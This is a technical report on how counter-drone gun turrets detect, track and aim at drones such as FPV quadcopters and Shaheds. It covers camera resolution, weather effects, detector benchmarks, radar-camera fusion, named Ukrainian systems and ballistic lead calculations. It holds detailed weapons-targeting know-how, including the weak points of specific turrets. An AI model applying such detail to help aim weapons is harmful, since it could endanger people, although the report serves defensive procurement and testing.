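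Fog weakens the contrast between a drone and the sky. Meteorologists commonly define visibility as the distance at which a dark object keeps 2% of its contrast. At half that distance it keeps about 14%, so a drone 1 km away is already faint when visibility is 2 km. Thermal cameras work better in haze and smoke than visible-light cameras do, because those particles are smaller than the infrared wavelengths. Fog droplets are about as large as the wavelengths, so dense fog blocks thermal cameras too. Rain absorbs infrared and evens out the temperature of everything it wets.

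In *Beyond Clear Skies*, Lenhard, Weinmann and Koch (2026) measured how weather affects drone detection with visible-light cameras, using a game engine to render the same flights in clear and bad weather. Averaged over several detectors, the share of drones missed rose by 16 percentage points in snow and 13 in fog. False alarms hardly changed, so an operator would have no sign that the system was missing more drones. Rain caused a moderate loss, but the simulation left out drops on the lens, so real rain may do more harm.

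Sun glare affects mainly the visible camera, and warm objects affect the thermal one. *Combining Visible and Infrared Spectrum Imagery using Machine Learning* (2020) covers both cases, with cameras facing a sunrise and drones flying near street lamps. In low-resolution thermal images, a lamp looked much like a drone, but the two were easy to tell apart in visible images.

### Pixels on target

How much detail a camera captures of a drone depends on the angle each pixel covers. A pixel that covers 0.1 milliradian spans 10 cm at 1 km, so at that distance a 0.3 m FPV drone is 3 pixels wide and a Shahed with a 2.5 m wingspan is 25.

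Detecting an object takes fewer pixels than recognising it, and identifying it takes more still. The usual thresholds come from John Johnson's tests of observers using night-vision equipment in the 1950s. Johnson measured detail in cycles, where one cycle is a dark line and a light line and needs at least two pixels. For a 50% chance of success, observers needed about 1 cycle across a target to detect it, 4 to recognise its class, such as a tank or a jeep, and 6.4 to identify which tank it was. Sjaardema, Smith and Birch (2015), in *History and Evolution of the Johnson Criteria*, warn that people remember the pixel counts but forget the conditions behind them, including contrast, clutter and viewing angle. Vollmerhausen and Jacobs, in *New metric for predicting target acquisition performance*, call the criteria fundamentally flawed because they ignore how clearly a camera shows anything coarser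 than its finest detail.

The counts are still useful for a first estimate. *A dataset for multi-sensor drone detection* (Svanström, Alonso-Fernandez and Englund, 2021) used an industry version that requires 5 pixels to detect a drone and 15 to recognise it. The study's thermal camera had 1.3 milliradian pixels, so a 0.4 m drone met the detection threshold at 60 m and the recognition threshold at 20 m. Johnson's ratio between recognition and identification would put the identification threshold at about 24 pixels. The table applies these thresholds to a camera with 0.1 milliradian pixels in clear air.

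| Target | Pixels at 1 km | Detected (5 pixels) | Recognised as a drone (15 pixels) | Type identified (24 pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPV drone, 0.3 m | 3 | 600 m | 200 m | 125 m |
| Shahed, 2.5 m span | 25 | 5,000 m | 1,670 m | 1,040 m |
| Geran-4, 3 m span | 30 | 6,000 m | 2,000 m | 1,250 m |

Preparation against a jet drone flying at 400 km/h has to begin when the drone is 1,560 m away. This camera would recognise a drone with a 2.5 m span about one second before it reached that distance. An FPV drone flying at 100 km/h would be 7 seconds away when the camera could first recognise it as a drone.

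The Shahed figures are optimistic because the 25 pixels are for the wingspan. A camera beside the drone's target sees the drone from the front, where the wing is a thin line. If the body is 0.4 m high, it is only 4 pixels tall at 1 km.

### Searching wide and aiming narrow

If the pixel count stays the same, making each pixel cover a smaller angle narrows the camera's view. A thermal camera 640 pixels wide, with each pixel spanning 0.1 milliradian, covers 3.7 degrees at a time, so it needs about 98 views to scan a full circle at one elevation angle. At half a second per view, the scan takes 49 seconds, during which a jet drone flies more than 5 km.

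A wide-angle camera can detect movement and direct narrower cameras towards it. Svanström and colleagues built a portable system that does this with a fish-eye camera covering 180 degrees. The software compares each frame with a model of the still background, marks the pixels that differ and follows the moving spots. A motorised platform then turns a thermal and a visible camera, each with a 24-degree view, towards the spot that the software has followed longest. On a turret, this simple rule would put a bird that had been circling for a minute ahead of a drone that had just appeared. The fish-eye camera also has coarse pixels of about 3 milliradians. An FPV drone fills one pixel at 100 m and a Shahed at about 800 m, so this arrangement suits small sites better than the defence of a power station against jets.

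A ring of fixed cameras does not need to scan, but it produces a lot of data. Covering a full circle to an elevation of 30 degrees with 0.1 milliradian pixels takes about 330 million pixels per frame.

The camera still has to search a little after a radar cue. A radar accurate to 2 degrees either way leaves a patch of sky 4 degrees wide, slightly wider than the narrow thermal camera's field of view. The camera must either look to both sides or start zoomed out, which puts fewer pixels on the drone.

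### From single frames to a track

Image recognition on a turret usually starts with a neural network trained on pictures in which people have marked the drones. In each frame, the network proposes boxes that may contain a drone and gives each one a confidence score. The software keeps the boxes that score above a threshold. As with radar, raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more drones.

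Many drone detectors belong to the YOLO family ("You Only Look Once"), which processes a whole picture in one pass. Common versions first shrink the picture to 640 by 640 pixels, so a drone 6 pixels wide in a 1,920-pixel-wide frame becomes only 2 pixels wide. Cutting the frame into tiles and processing each at full resolution avoids this loss. In the 2026 weather study, Lenhard and colleagues found that tiling cut the share of the smallest drones missed in one long-range test from 74% to 43%. However, the share of detections that were false rose from 24% to 43%, and processing time rose from 12 to more than 50 milliseconds per frame. At 12 milliseconds for each 640-pixel tile, the 330-million-pixel ring would take one such processor almost 10 seconds per frame.

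Movement then helps confirm the proposals. A common method is the *Kalman filter*, which predicts an object's position in the next frame from its past motion. If a new detection appears near the prediction, the software extends the track and corrects its estimate. A reflection that appears in only one frame never becomes a track. *Track Boosting and Synthetic Data Aided Drone Detection* (2021) uses this method to remove false detections. Tracking does little to rule out distant birds, which also fly along smooth paths. *Sequence Models for Drone vs Bird Classification* (2022) adds a second network that examines a series of frames, because the wing movements that distinguish a bird are often invisible in a single frame.

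A tracker follows the drone between detections. Many trackers store a small picture of the drone and look for the best match near its last position. This is fast, but the tracker may lose a drone that passes behind a tree and comes out elsewhere, and the detector then has to find it again.

Using several frames can partly make up for a weak detector. If a detector misses a drone in half of all frames and the misses are independent, the chance of missing it in five consecutive frames is about 3%, and five frames take only a fifth of a second at 25 frames a second. In practice the chance is higher because misses come in runs. Dark trees that hide the drone in one frame are still behind it in the next.

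The camera can also interrupt a track. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (Lenhard, Kels and Koch, 2026) shows a detector losing a clearly visible drone when the camera appears to have adjusted its contrast automatically. Many thermal cameras also close a shutter periodically to recalibrate, which briefly stops the picture. Export rules limit some thermal cameras to fewer than 9 frames a second, and at that rate a jet drone moves 12 m between frames. The recorder may repeat frames to produce video at an ordinary frame rate, so a buyer should ask for the sensor's own frame rate.

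### What the benchmarks measure

Researchers compare detectors on public sets of labelled images, usually by *average precision*, which combines missed drones and false detections into a number from 0 to 1. A detection normally counts as correct if the area shared by its box and the true box is at least half the area the two boxes cover together.

Tracking tests often use *state accuracy*, which averages the overlap between the tracker's box and the true box over every frame and gives credit for correctly reporting that the drone is out of sight. On small targets, tiny errors lower this score sharply. If the true box is 5 by 5 pixels and the tracker's box is one pixel too far right and one too low, the overlap is only 0.47. With 0.1 milliradian pixels, that error is about 14 cm at 1 km, which is trivial for a gun.

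The best-known tests differ greatly in difficulty. Anti-UAV consists of 318 paired visible and thermal videos. *CST Anti-UAV* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a harder thermal test, built because most drones in Anti-UAV are fairly large and the backgrounds are simple. In its 220 videos, 95% of the marked drones measure 30 pixels or less from corner to corner, compared with a third in Anti-UAV410, the extended version of Anti-UAV. Drone-vs-Bird tests whether detectors can tell drones from birds in visible-light video. *Securing the Skies* (Dong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) lists one detector's scores as 0.970 on an easy test, 0.678 on Anti-UAV and 0.498 on Drone-vs-Bird. *Improving Small Drone Detection Through Multi-Scale Processing and Data Augmentation* (2025) reports a higher Drone-vs-Bird score on seven validation videos, where adding tiles raised it from 0.552 to 0.739.

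| Test | Camera | Task and metric | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUT Anti-UAV | Visible | Detection, average precision | 0.965, with 4% of drones missed | Lenhard and colleagues |
| LRDDv2 (long range) | Visible | Detection, average precision | 0.530, with 49% missed | Lenhard and colleagues |
| Drone-vs-Bird, 7 videos | Visible | Detection, average precision | 0.739 | *Improving Small Drone Detection* |
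| CST Anti-UAV | Thermal | Detection, average precision | 0.731, with 47% missed | Lenhard and colleagues |
| Anti-UAV410 | Thermal | Tracking, state accuracy | 67.7% | Xie and colleagues |
| CST Anti-UAV | Thermal | Tracking, state accuracy | 35.9% | Xie and colleagues |

The tracking figures date from mid-2025, and newer trackers such as *UAUTrack* (2025) outperform most earlier ones on Anti-UAV410. Many tracking tests are also easier than a turret's task because they mark the drone in the first frame. In AntiUAV600, a set of 600 thermal videos, the software must find the drone itself, according to *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Anti-UAV Detection via Evidential Fusion and Conflict-Discounted Belief Aggregation* (2026).

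Xie and colleagues also ran their trackers on a server with eight data-centre graphics processors, far more than a turret is likely to carry. *Edge-Aware Thermal Infrared UAV Swarm Tracking* (2026) points out that the established Anti-UAV tests do not explicitly account for efficiency on small computers. A supplier's score is useful only if it was measured on the turret's own computer at full frame rate.

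### Where the scores fall

**Backgrounds.** In the 2026 thermal study, Lenhard and colleagues trained a detector on part of CST Anti-UAV and tested it on the rest. It missed 12% of drones over water and 22% against the sky, but 51% against mountains, 64% against buildings and 68% in urban scenes. Thermal crossover raised the share missed from 38% to 65%. These results suggest placing a turret where its camera looks up at drones against the sky, and that an FPV drone flying below the treetops is much harder to detect than a Shahed overhead.

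**New places and cameras.** Detectors often do much worse on images from a source absent from their training data. A detector trained on recordings from Hamburg missed 89% of the drones in CST Anti-UAV, while the same network trained on CST's own videos missed 54%. A detector trained on CST missed 99.9% of the drones in a dataset that uses false colours for temperature. Detectors for visible-light cameras have the same problem. In *LRDDv2* (2025), a detector trained on Drone-vs-Bird scored 0.376 and 0.510 on two other datasets, and adding long-range images to its training raised these scores to 0.463 and 0.644. A test officer should therefore insist on a trial at a site where the supplier has never recorded.

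The thermal detector missed 71% of drones covering less than an 8-by-8-pixel area, 45% of those between 8 and 16 pixels on a side, and 34% of those between 16 and 32. Low contrast makes small targets even harder to detect. *Traditional and Recent Approaches for Infrared Small Target Detection* (2026) describes detection as extremely challenging when the signal is less than three times as strong as the surrounding clutter.

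Drones that appear larger in the image can still be hard to detect. The same detector missed 69% of drones between 32 and 96 pixels on a side, probably because they made up less than 1% of the labelled examples. This matters for Shaheds, which look large when they are close. There is little public data on them because most open datasets show small quadcopters. Even *SET-260*, a nine-nation NATO campaign that measured drones in bands from ultraviolet to long-wave infrared, included only one fixed-wing type, a small Parrot Disco. Good results against quadcopters are therefore weak evidence that a turret can protect a power station from Shaheds. The supplier needs to show results for Shahed-type drones at every distance from first detection to the shot.

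**Birds.** At long range, a bird and a drone may both be a few dark pixels. *EGD-YOLO* (2025) combines visible and thermal images to separate them and reports that 90% of its detections were correct. Its average precision was only 0.425 on a stricter version of the score that also requires closely fitting boxes. Watching an object over time helps more than a better single image. *BirdRecorder's AI on Sky* (2025), which describes a camera system that protects birds of prey near wind turbines, reports more than 99% accuracy in identifying the species after 3 to 4 seconds of changing posture. A jet drone flying at 400 km/h covers 330 to 440 m in that time, so waiting that long is reasonable for a slow object that might be a gull, but not for one that fast.

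### Measuring distance

A camera with 0.1 milliradian pixels can locate a drone to within about 10 cm sideways at 1 km, while the radar in the 2025 field test was wrong by 26 m on average. But a small drone nearby and a large one far away can look the same in a single picture, and the gun needs the distance to calculate how long the bullet will fly. An error of 100 m changes the flight time by at least a tenth of a second, and a jet drone crossing in front of the turret moves about 11 m in a tenth of a second.

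**Known size.** If the software knows a drone's width, it can calculate the distance by dividing that width by the angle the drone covers in radians. A 2.5 m Shahed that covers 2.5 milliradians is 1 km away. If that Shahed is 25 pixels wide, a one-pixel error shifts the result by about 40 m, but for an FPV drone 3 pixels wide, the same error shifts it by about a third. If the software mistakes a Geran-4 with a 3 m span for a 2.5 m Shahed, it will calculate a distance of about 830 m when the drone is 1 km away. A turned or banked drone looks narrower, so the calculated distance is too long.

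A drone appears in slightly different directions from two separated cameras, and the difference gives its distance. The distance error is roughly R² × e ÷ b, where R is the distance, e is the error in the angle between the two lines of sight and b is the separation. With an angle error of 0.1 milliradian and a drone at 1 km, the distance error is 100 m for cameras 1 m apart and 10 m for cameras 10 m apart. At 300 m, the error for cameras 1 m apart is only 9 m, so a short separation may be enough against FPV drones. Widely separated cameras must stay aligned and take pictures at the same moment. If two cameras 10 m apart take their pictures a hundredth of a second apart, a jet drone crossing at 1 km moves 1.1 m in that time, which adds a distance error of about 110 m.

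A laser rangefinder times the return of a light pulse and typically measures distance to within a few metres. Driggers, Tener and colleagues used one to measure the true distance to drones when testing thermal cameras. A rangefinder is not passive, but its narrow beam is much harder to detect from the side than a radar's. A beam 1 milliradian wide is 1 m across at 1 km, so the camera has to keep the drone close to the centre of the picture. An FPV drone fills only about a tenth of that beam, and the rest of the light may reflect off trees behind the drone and give a false distance.

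### What microphones add

Microphones are also passive and need no line of sight, so they can detect a drone behind a row of trees. Dong and colleagues list 98.9% accuracy for software that separates drones from other sounds, on a set of about 1,300 recorded clips. The main weakness of microphones is their short range. The longest range that Svanström and colleagues found in earlier work was 290 m, for a small quadcopter and an array of 120 microphones. Noise from wind, traffic and the turret's own gun shortens the range. A Shahed's piston engine is much louder and can be heard from farther away.

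Sound also takes 2.9 seconds to travel 1 km. A jet drone flies more than 300 m in that time, so the microphones point to where the drone was. Microphones can therefore switch on a radar or direct a camera to the part of the sky to search, but they cannot aim a gun.

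## Combining radar and cameras into one track

A radar measures distance well and direction badly, and a camera does the opposite. A computer that combines the radar's distance with the camera's direction can locate a drone 1 km away to about 1 m in distance and 10 cm sideways.

Many suppliers use radar to search and a camera to inspect what it finds, according to *A review of UAV Visual Detection and Tracking Methods* (2023). Sky Sentinel's optics search much better once a radar that also measures height has narrowed the area of sky to search, according to Δημητρίου's *Sky Sentinel, πώς ένα πολυβόλο 12,7 χιλιοστών έγινε κυνηγός αεριωθούμενων drone* (2026).

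The camera can also guide the radar. Wu, Xiang and Yang (2026), in *A Camera-Cooperative ISAC Framework for Multimodal Non-Cooperative UAVs Sensing*, use a fixed camera to watch the sky and a mobile-phone base station to measure the drone by its radio echo. In simulations on recorded data, the camera cut the time the station spent finding the right beam by 71% on average. This helps a base station, which needs its antenna for calls, but the method suits a turret less well because a camera with enough detail to detect a distant drone covers only a small part of the sky.

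### From radar track to camera picture

Cueing a camera from a radar takes six steps.

1. The radar builds a track and sends the turret the drone's position, its velocity and the time of the measurement.
2. The turret's computer converts the position to its own viewpoint. If the drone is 1 km north of the turret and the radar stands 500 m to the east, the radar measures 1,118 m in a direction 27 degrees west of north, while the camera has to point due north.
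3. The computer predicts where the drone will be when the camera gets there. If the mount needs a second to turn, a jet drone crossing at 400 km/h moves 111 m in that time, or about 6 degrees at 1 km.
4. The mount turns, and the camera zooms out far enough to allow for errors in the cue.
5. Software looks for a drone in the picture and checks whether each candidate's size and movement fit the radar track.
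6. The computer joins the two sets of measurements into one track. The camera zooms in, a laser rangefinder may take over the distance measurement, and the radar can spend more of its time searching.

Suppose the radar report is 0.25 seconds old, the link adds 0.1 seconds, the mount takes one second to turn and the software needs five frames at 25 frames a second to confirm the drone. The handover then takes about 1.5 seconds, and a jet drone flies about 170 m in that time.

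### How wide the first view has to be

The camera's first view has to be wide enough to cover all the errors in the cue. The table adds up these errors for a jet drone crossing in front of the turret and a thermal camera with a 3.7-degree field of view.

| Source of error | At 1,000 m | At 500 m |
|---|---|---|
| Radar direction wrong by 1 degree | 17 m | 9 m |
| Uncorrected delay of 0.1 seconds | 11 m | 11 m |
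| Turret misaligned by 0.5 degrees | 9 m | 4 m |
| All three in the same direction | 37 m | 24 m |
| Half the width of the camera's view | 32 m | 16 m |

If all the errors point the same way, which they seldom do, the drone is outside the camera's view at both distances. If the errors are independent, the total is the square root of the sum of their squares, or 22 m at 1,000 m and 15 m at 500 m. The handover would then usually succeed at 1,000 m and only just succeed at 500 m. A late handover is harder because the camera's view covers less width at shorter distances, while the delay still adds 11 m of error. Delay matters less for a drone flying straight at the turret, because its distance changes during the delay but its direction hardly does.

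A buyer should also ask what an accuracy of 1 degree means. If it is one standard deviation and the errors follow a bell curve, about a third of radar reports will be off by more than 1 degree, and the camera has to cover 2 degrees on either side of the reported direction to include the drone 95% of the time.

Zooming out solves this, but targets then cover fewer pixels. With the same 640 pixels spread over 10 degrees, a Shahed's wingspan covers 9 pixels at 1 km, enough to detect it but not to recognise it, and an FPV drone covers one. The camera then has to zoom in on the detected spot. A wide view also takes in more birds.

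Placing the radar well to one side of the turret can help, because a radar's error is small along its line of sight and large across it. When the radar's line of sight to the drone crosses the turret's at right angles, the radar's accurate distance measurement gives the turret an accurate left-right direction. The 17 m error then mostly affects the turret's distance to the drone, which a laser rangefinder can correct. The height error remains.

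### Alignment and time stamps

An *alignment error* is a constant difference between the directions in which two sensors place the same object. If the crew sets a turret's north wrong by 1 degree, every cue is 17 m off to the same side at 1 km. Averaging many reports does not remove the error, because every report contains it. If a trailer leans 1 degree to the east, its camera points 17 m too low at a drone 1 km to the east and 17 m too high at one 1 km to the west, so a check in a single direction can miss the fault.

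The usual way to align the sensors is to fly a drone that records its own position accurately, compare that with what each sensor reports, and correct the difference. The crew must repeat this whenever the trailer moves. Recoil on the mount can also disturb the alignment. The Sky Sentinel engineers told Kabachynskyi that slack is easier to find and fix in a single prototype than in mass production, so a buyer should test the alignment of several production turrets.

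Delay does far more harm when the computer doesn't account for it. If a radar report is a quarter of a second old and carries an accurate time stamp, the computer can use the drone's track to predict its current position. The prediction is wrong only by as much as the drone has turned or changed speed since the report. At a sideways acceleration of 20 metres per second squared, about twice that of gravity, the error is ½ × 20 × 0.25², or 0.6 m. If the computer treats the same report as new, it places a jet drone 28 m behind its true position.

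Time stamps work only if the clocks agree. Two clocks a tenth of a second apart produce the same 11 m error as an uncorrected delay. Satellite signals are a common way to synchronize clocks, and Dickerson and colleagues used them for the radio receivers in their field test. Jamming can block those signals, so a buyer in a war zone should ask how long the clocks stay accurate without them.

### How a tracking filter combines the measurements

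The Kalman filter that links camera detections from frame to frame can also combine radar and camera measurements. Each time a measurement arrives from either sensor, the filter moves its prediction part of the way toward that measurement. The more uncertain the prediction is relative to the measurement, the further it moves.

For example, suppose the predicted sideways position has a typical error of 10 m, and a radar report with a typical error of 20 m places the drone 15 m further to the right. The filter moves the estimate 10² ÷ (10² + 20²), or one fifth, of the way to the radar position, which is 3 m. The estimate's typical error falls from 10 m to 8.9 m. If a camera with a typical error of 0.1 m then reports a sideways position, the filter moves the estimate almost all the way there. The estimated distance hardly changes, because the camera measures only direction.

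Dickerson and colleagues used a filter of this kind that assumed the drone kept a constant velocity between measurements. If the gap between a measurement and the prediction was larger than 95% of normal errors, the filter ignored the measurement and *coasted*, extending the drone's last estimated path until a valid measurement arrived. It coasted for about 5% of the steps, with an average error of 28 m in those steps and 22 m in the others.

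Coasting keeps a track alive through a short gap in detections, but the position shown is a guess, and the display ought to mark it as one. A filter that gives its own predictions a lot of weight produces a smooth track but overshoots when the drone turns. Giving the measurements more weight helps it follow turns but passes more of the radar's noise on to the mount. An FPV drone that makes a right-angle turn at 100 km/h is 39 m from its straight-line predicted position one second later. A filter that suits Shaheds flying long straight legs may therefore do badly against FPV drones, so a supplier should show results for both.

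### Finished tracks or raw data

Tao and colleagues distinguish three levels of sensor fusion, from early to late. Data-level fusion combines the raw measurements, which keeps the most information but is very sensitive to noise. Feature-level fusion extracts characteristics such as shape or micro-Doppler from each sensor's data and feeds them together into one classifier. In decision-level fusion, each sensor makes its own preliminary identification, and the system combines the results.

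A turret that receives finished tracks from a radar works much like decision-level fusion. This makes it easy to connect equipment from different manufacturers, and each sensor keeps working if another fails. But weak signals are discarded before they can be combined. A faint radar echo and a three-pixel dot in the camera image never become tracks if each is below its sensor's threshold, even if both come from the same spot. A system that compares raw data can use these weaker signals. If each threshold is low enough that noise crosses it at one position in a hundred, and the noise in the two sensors is independent, noise will cross both thresholds at only one position in ten thousand. Such a system also needs better alignment, since a one-degree error would compare the echo with the wrong part of the image.

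A tracking filter can underestimate its error if the radar has already smoothed the positions it reports, as Dickerson and colleagues suspect theirs did. Successive reports from such a radar share much the same error. If the filter receives four of them and treats their errors as independent, it calculates that the error has halved when it has barely changed. Because the track then looks more precise than it is, the camera may start with too narrow a view.

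*Early versus Late RGB-Infrared Fusion for Counter-UAV Detection* (2026) found a similar trade-off in combining visible and thermal images. Blending the images before detection worked better for general use, but it needed a specially trained network and accurate alignment. Running detection separately on each image worked better at night, when the visible camera was useless. The researchers designed their system for cameras on drones that look at other drones, so the result may not apply to a turret on the ground.

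Most recent systems have no explicit model of how reliable each sensor is, according to *Evidential Deep Learning for Multi-Modal Anti-UAV Detection* (2026). The paper describes an exception that gave visible and thermal cameras less weight when they disagreed. It did no better than plain averaging, because the two cameras almost never disagreed in the test data. The test is therefore little evidence of how the method would perform on a foggy night when the radar registers a drone and the camera shows empty sky, so a buyer has to recreate that case in a trial.

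### When the camera follows the wrong object

A fused track is useful only if both sensors are measuring the same object. Deciding which detection belongs to which track is called *association*, and a mistake can leave the radar tracking the drone while the camera tracks a bird.

Birds are the most likely cause of a false match between radar and camera. If 20 birds are scattered over a patch of sky 60 degrees wide and 20 degrees high, a camera with a 3.7 by 2.9 degree field of view will have at least one in the picture about one time in six, and a camera with a 10 by 8 degree field of view about three times in four. Apparent size alone cannot distinguish a bird from a drone, since a gull with a 1.4 m wingspan at 560 m covers the same angle as a Shahed at 1 km. A laser rangefinder can distinguish them, because it will measure 560 m to the gull while the radar range to the Shahed is 1,000 m.

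Movement is another check, and it works best on targets that cross the camera's view. A gull crossing at 12 metres a second, 560 m away, moves through about 21 milliradians a second, compared with 51 for a propeller Shahed at 1 km. But a Shahed flying almost straight at the camera hardly moves in the picture, so the software has to rely on its decreasing distance.

Two drones close together cause a different error. If they fly 20 m apart at the same distance of 1 km, a radar with a 2-degree beam may report them as one track, while the camera shows two. When the gun brings one down, the radar track continues. A system that checks the result by radar may then record a miss, and one that checks by camera may record a kill and close the only track while the other drone is still flying.

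When two tracks cross, the software can also swap their identities. A swap between two attackers wastes a few rounds, but Ukrainian interceptor drones fly in the same airspace, so a swap could aim the gun at one of them. If the software switches from an approved target to another object, the operator's approval should lapse.

Researchers have tried to automate association for small drones. The survey *Radar and Camera Fusion for Object Detection and Tracking* (2024) mentions a neural network that learns to match camera detections with radar points. Wu and colleagues avoid the problem because their model assumes a single drone in each picture.

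### What fusion gained in experiments

Three experiments give figures for single sensors and for the combination.

| Experiment | What it measured | Single sensors | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dickerson and colleagues | Average position error, and share of the flight covered | Radar 21.0 m (77%), radio receivers 25.8 m (58%) | 21.9 m (100%) |
| Svanström and colleagues | Share of detection opportunities in which the system recognised the drone | Visible-light camera 67% (best single sensor) | 78% |
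| *Integrated Multimodal AI System* | Average detection rate | 91.8% | 94.2% |

Dickerson and colleagues combined the radar with radio receivers on four towers, which located the drone from differences in when its signal reached each tower. Alone, the receivers gave one position about every four seconds, and before filtering they were wrong by 472 m on average and by nearly 5 km at worst. The filter discarded the outliers and used the rest where the radar was weak. This restored full coverage without improving accuracy. Compared with the radar's unfiltered output, which also covered the whole flight, the average error fell by only about 4 m. The largest error, which matters more for cueing a camera, fell from 196 m to 109 m.

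The test also favoured the filter. The researchers set each sensor's weight from its errors against the drone's recorded position, which no turret has for a hostile drone. Their drone carried a transmitter that the receivers could locate, so the result does not apply to drones controlled through fibre-optic cables.

Svanström and colleagues built a system that combines cameras and a microphone, without radar. Its operator can choose how many sensors must agree before it reports a drone. In one example, requiring two removed every false detection, but this setting also makes the system miss more drones. If two independent sensors each recognise a drone 67% of the time, at least one will do so 89% of the time, but both will do so only 45% of the time. A sensible design would start tracking when one sensor reports a drone and require two to agree before anyone may fire.

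*Integrated Multimodal AI System for Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning, Object Sensing, and Damage Analysis* (2026) ran a thermal and a visible-light detector on the same drone footage and counted a detection if either found the drone. This cut the share of missed frames from 8.2% to 5.8%, so the second camera recovered fewer than a third of the missed frames, although the paper describes the two detectors' failures as largely separate. This method also keeps the false alarms from both detectors.

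None of these three experiments paired a radar with a camera, as most turrets do. A buyer should ask the supplier for the same table for the turret itself, with results for radar alone, camera alone and both on the same flights.

### Three arrangements

Sky Sentinel needs outside radar data to point its optics, which must then keep the drone in view throughout the engagement, according to Kabachynskyi. Ukrainian companies are still improving the radar connection. RBC-Ukraine's *Проти "Шахедів"* (November 2026) describes the integration of Polish SKYctrl radars with Sky Sentinel turrets as work in progress, although its headline says they are now one system. Internetua (2026) also reports that the radars' importer, Global Saling, is working with the turret's manufacturer on the connection. Ukraine already has at least 200 of these radars.

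The turret's connection to radar may explain why sources disagree about how it copes with bad weather. The U.S. Army paper lists adverse weather as a weakness, while UNITED24 (2026), the government's fundraising platform, states that the turrets can detect targets even in difficult weather. Global Saling says its radars work in fog, so the turret may well still detect targets, but radar is too coarse to aim the gun.

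If the radar data stops, a camera that already has the drone in view can keep tracking it with a rangefinder, so the loss mainly affects finding the next target. An old radar cue quickly becomes too inaccurate to use. If the track's estimate of the drone's velocity is wrong by 10 metres a second, its position error grows by 10 m every second. An error that starts at 17 m exceeds the half-width of a 3.7-degree view at 1 km after about 1.5 seconds. Without a new cue, a camera with that field of view needs 49 seconds to search the full circle.

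**Khyzhak** searches with its own cameras. UNITED24 Media lists a thermal camera with a 48-degree view for detection, another with a 15-degree view for aiming, and a laser rangefinder. The wide camera covers 13% of the circle, and UNITED24 Media warns that drones can approach through the gaps if the turret has no radar or other sensor. The publication estimates that the turret turns at about 10 degrees a second, so a half-turn would take 18 seconds. An FPV drone at 100 km/h flies 500 m in that time.

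dev.ua (2025) reports that the automatic recognition works against drones between 50 and 220 m away. This is plausible for the narrow camera. If it has 640 pixels across, which is common, a drone 30 to 50 cm wide covers 5 pixels at about 150 to 240 m. On the wide camera, it would do so only at about 45 to 75 m. Khyzhak therefore needs someone or something else to tell it where to look, despite a gun with a range of up to 800 m. The estimated turning speed deserves a test as well, because a drone crossing at 100 km/h moves faster than 10 degrees a second once it is closer than 160 m. Either the turret turns faster than that or it depends on drones flying towards it.

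TWZ's *Little Radar-Toting Robotic Gun Vehicle Aims To Protect Squads From Drones* describes the Hunter WOLF, a six-wheeled unmanned vehicle that carries a small radar beside a remotely controlled rifle. The rifle's sight contains a camera and a laser rangefinder. The manufacturer says the radar's range is up to 30 km, depending on the target. TWZ could not establish whether the radar points the gun directly, though it considers this likely. If it does not, an operator has to read the radar display and turn the gun by hand, which takes seconds and is usually too slow for a turret defending against drones.

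Mounting the radar on the same vehicle as the camera and gun keeps the distance between radar and gun fixed and removes the need to convert between distant viewpoints. But the radar's signal reveals the position of the gun and any soldiers nearby, unless the crew switches the radar off and relies on the camera.

| | Sky Sentinel | Khyzhak | Hunter WOLF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the cue | Outside radar | Its own wide camera, or a person | Radar on the same vehicle |
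| If the radar fails | Slow search with its own optics | No change, unless an outside radar was helping | Camera only, with less warning |
| If the cameras fail | Warning only, no accurate aim | No detection and no aim | Warning only, no accurate aim |
| If the data link fails | No cue for the next target | No way for the operator to approve a shot | No remote control by the operator |

### Signs of bad fusion in a demonstration

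Most faults in fusion are visible on the operator's screen, and an observer needs no access to the software to notice them.

- The drone appears off-centre on the same side whenever the camera turns to it, whichever way it is flying. This points to an alignment error.
- The drone appears ahead of the centre when it flies left to right and also when it flies right to left, and further ahead the faster it flies. This points to an uncorrected delay.
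- The screen shows two symbols for one drone, or one symbol for two.
- The symbol jumps each time a radar report arrives. The two sensors disagree, and the filter is pulling the track back and forth.
- The track number changes in mid-flight. The system lost the drone and started again, and any earlier identification or approval may no longer apply.
- The symbol glides on smoothly while the drone is behind trees, with no mark to show that the position is a prediction.
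- The symbol runs wide when the drone turns, or the supplier flies only straight legs.
- An operator nudges the camera towards the drone by hand. The observer should time the handover from the first radar track to the confirmed picture, and count how many handovers succeed without help.
- The target drone broadcasts its position. The supplier should show that the turret does not receive it.
- The supplier declines to repeat a flight with the radar off, and then with the camera covered.

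## Hitting the target: aim, spread and ammunition

A turret that has located a drone to within a metre still has to predict where the drone will be when the bullet arrives. The prediction is never exact, so the chance of a hit depends on the size of the error, how widely the rounds spread and the type of round.

### What fire control has to estimate

The computer starts with the drone's position and velocity and usually assumes that the drone will keep flying the same way. It then needs the bullet's flight time. *Drag*, the resistance of the air, slows a heavy machine-gun bullet, so it takes about 1.2 seconds to cover 800 m. Gravity pulls the bullet down by about 7 m in that time, so the gun has to aim that much higher.

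A crosswind of 5 metres a second pushes the same bullet about 1.5 m sideways. A crosswind usually matters far more than a headwind or tailwind (Strohm, 2013, *An Introduction to the Sources of Delivery Error for Direct-Fire Ballistic Projectiles*, US Army Research Laboratory). The wind can also vary along the bullet's path, so a wind sensor on the turret removes only part of the error.

If the gun is on a moving vehicle, the computer also has to allow for the vehicle's motion. A vehicle moving at 36 km/h at right angles to the line of fire carries its bullets about 9 m sideways over 800 m. A bump that tilts the gun by 1 degree at the moment of firing moves the shot by 14 m at that range.

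### A jet drone and a quadcopter

Suppose a jet drone crosses in front of the turret at 111 metres a second, 800 m away. If the round takes 1.2 seconds to reach it, the gun must aim about 133 m ahead of the drone. The table compares this shot with one at a small quadcopter that crosses at 10 metres a second, 300 m away.

| | Jet drone at 800 m | Quadcopter at 300 m |
|---|---|---|
| Flight time | 1.2 s | 0.4 s |
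| Lead | 133 m | 4 m |
| Miss from a 3% error in the drone's speed | 4 m | 0.1 m |
| Miss from 1 milliradian of pointing error | 0.8 m | 0.3 m |
| Miss if the drone starts a 1 g turn as the gun fires | 7 m | 0.8 m |
| Size of the drone | 3.5 m long | 0.3 m across |

A small error in speed is enough to miss the jet drone completely, while a pointing error of 1 milliradian moves the shot by less than a quarter of the drone's length. The same speed error hardly matters against the quadcopter, but the pointing error moves the shot by the drone's full width. A sudden turn makes the shot miss either target, and quadcopters turn much more often than Shahed-type drones, which usually fly long, straight legs.

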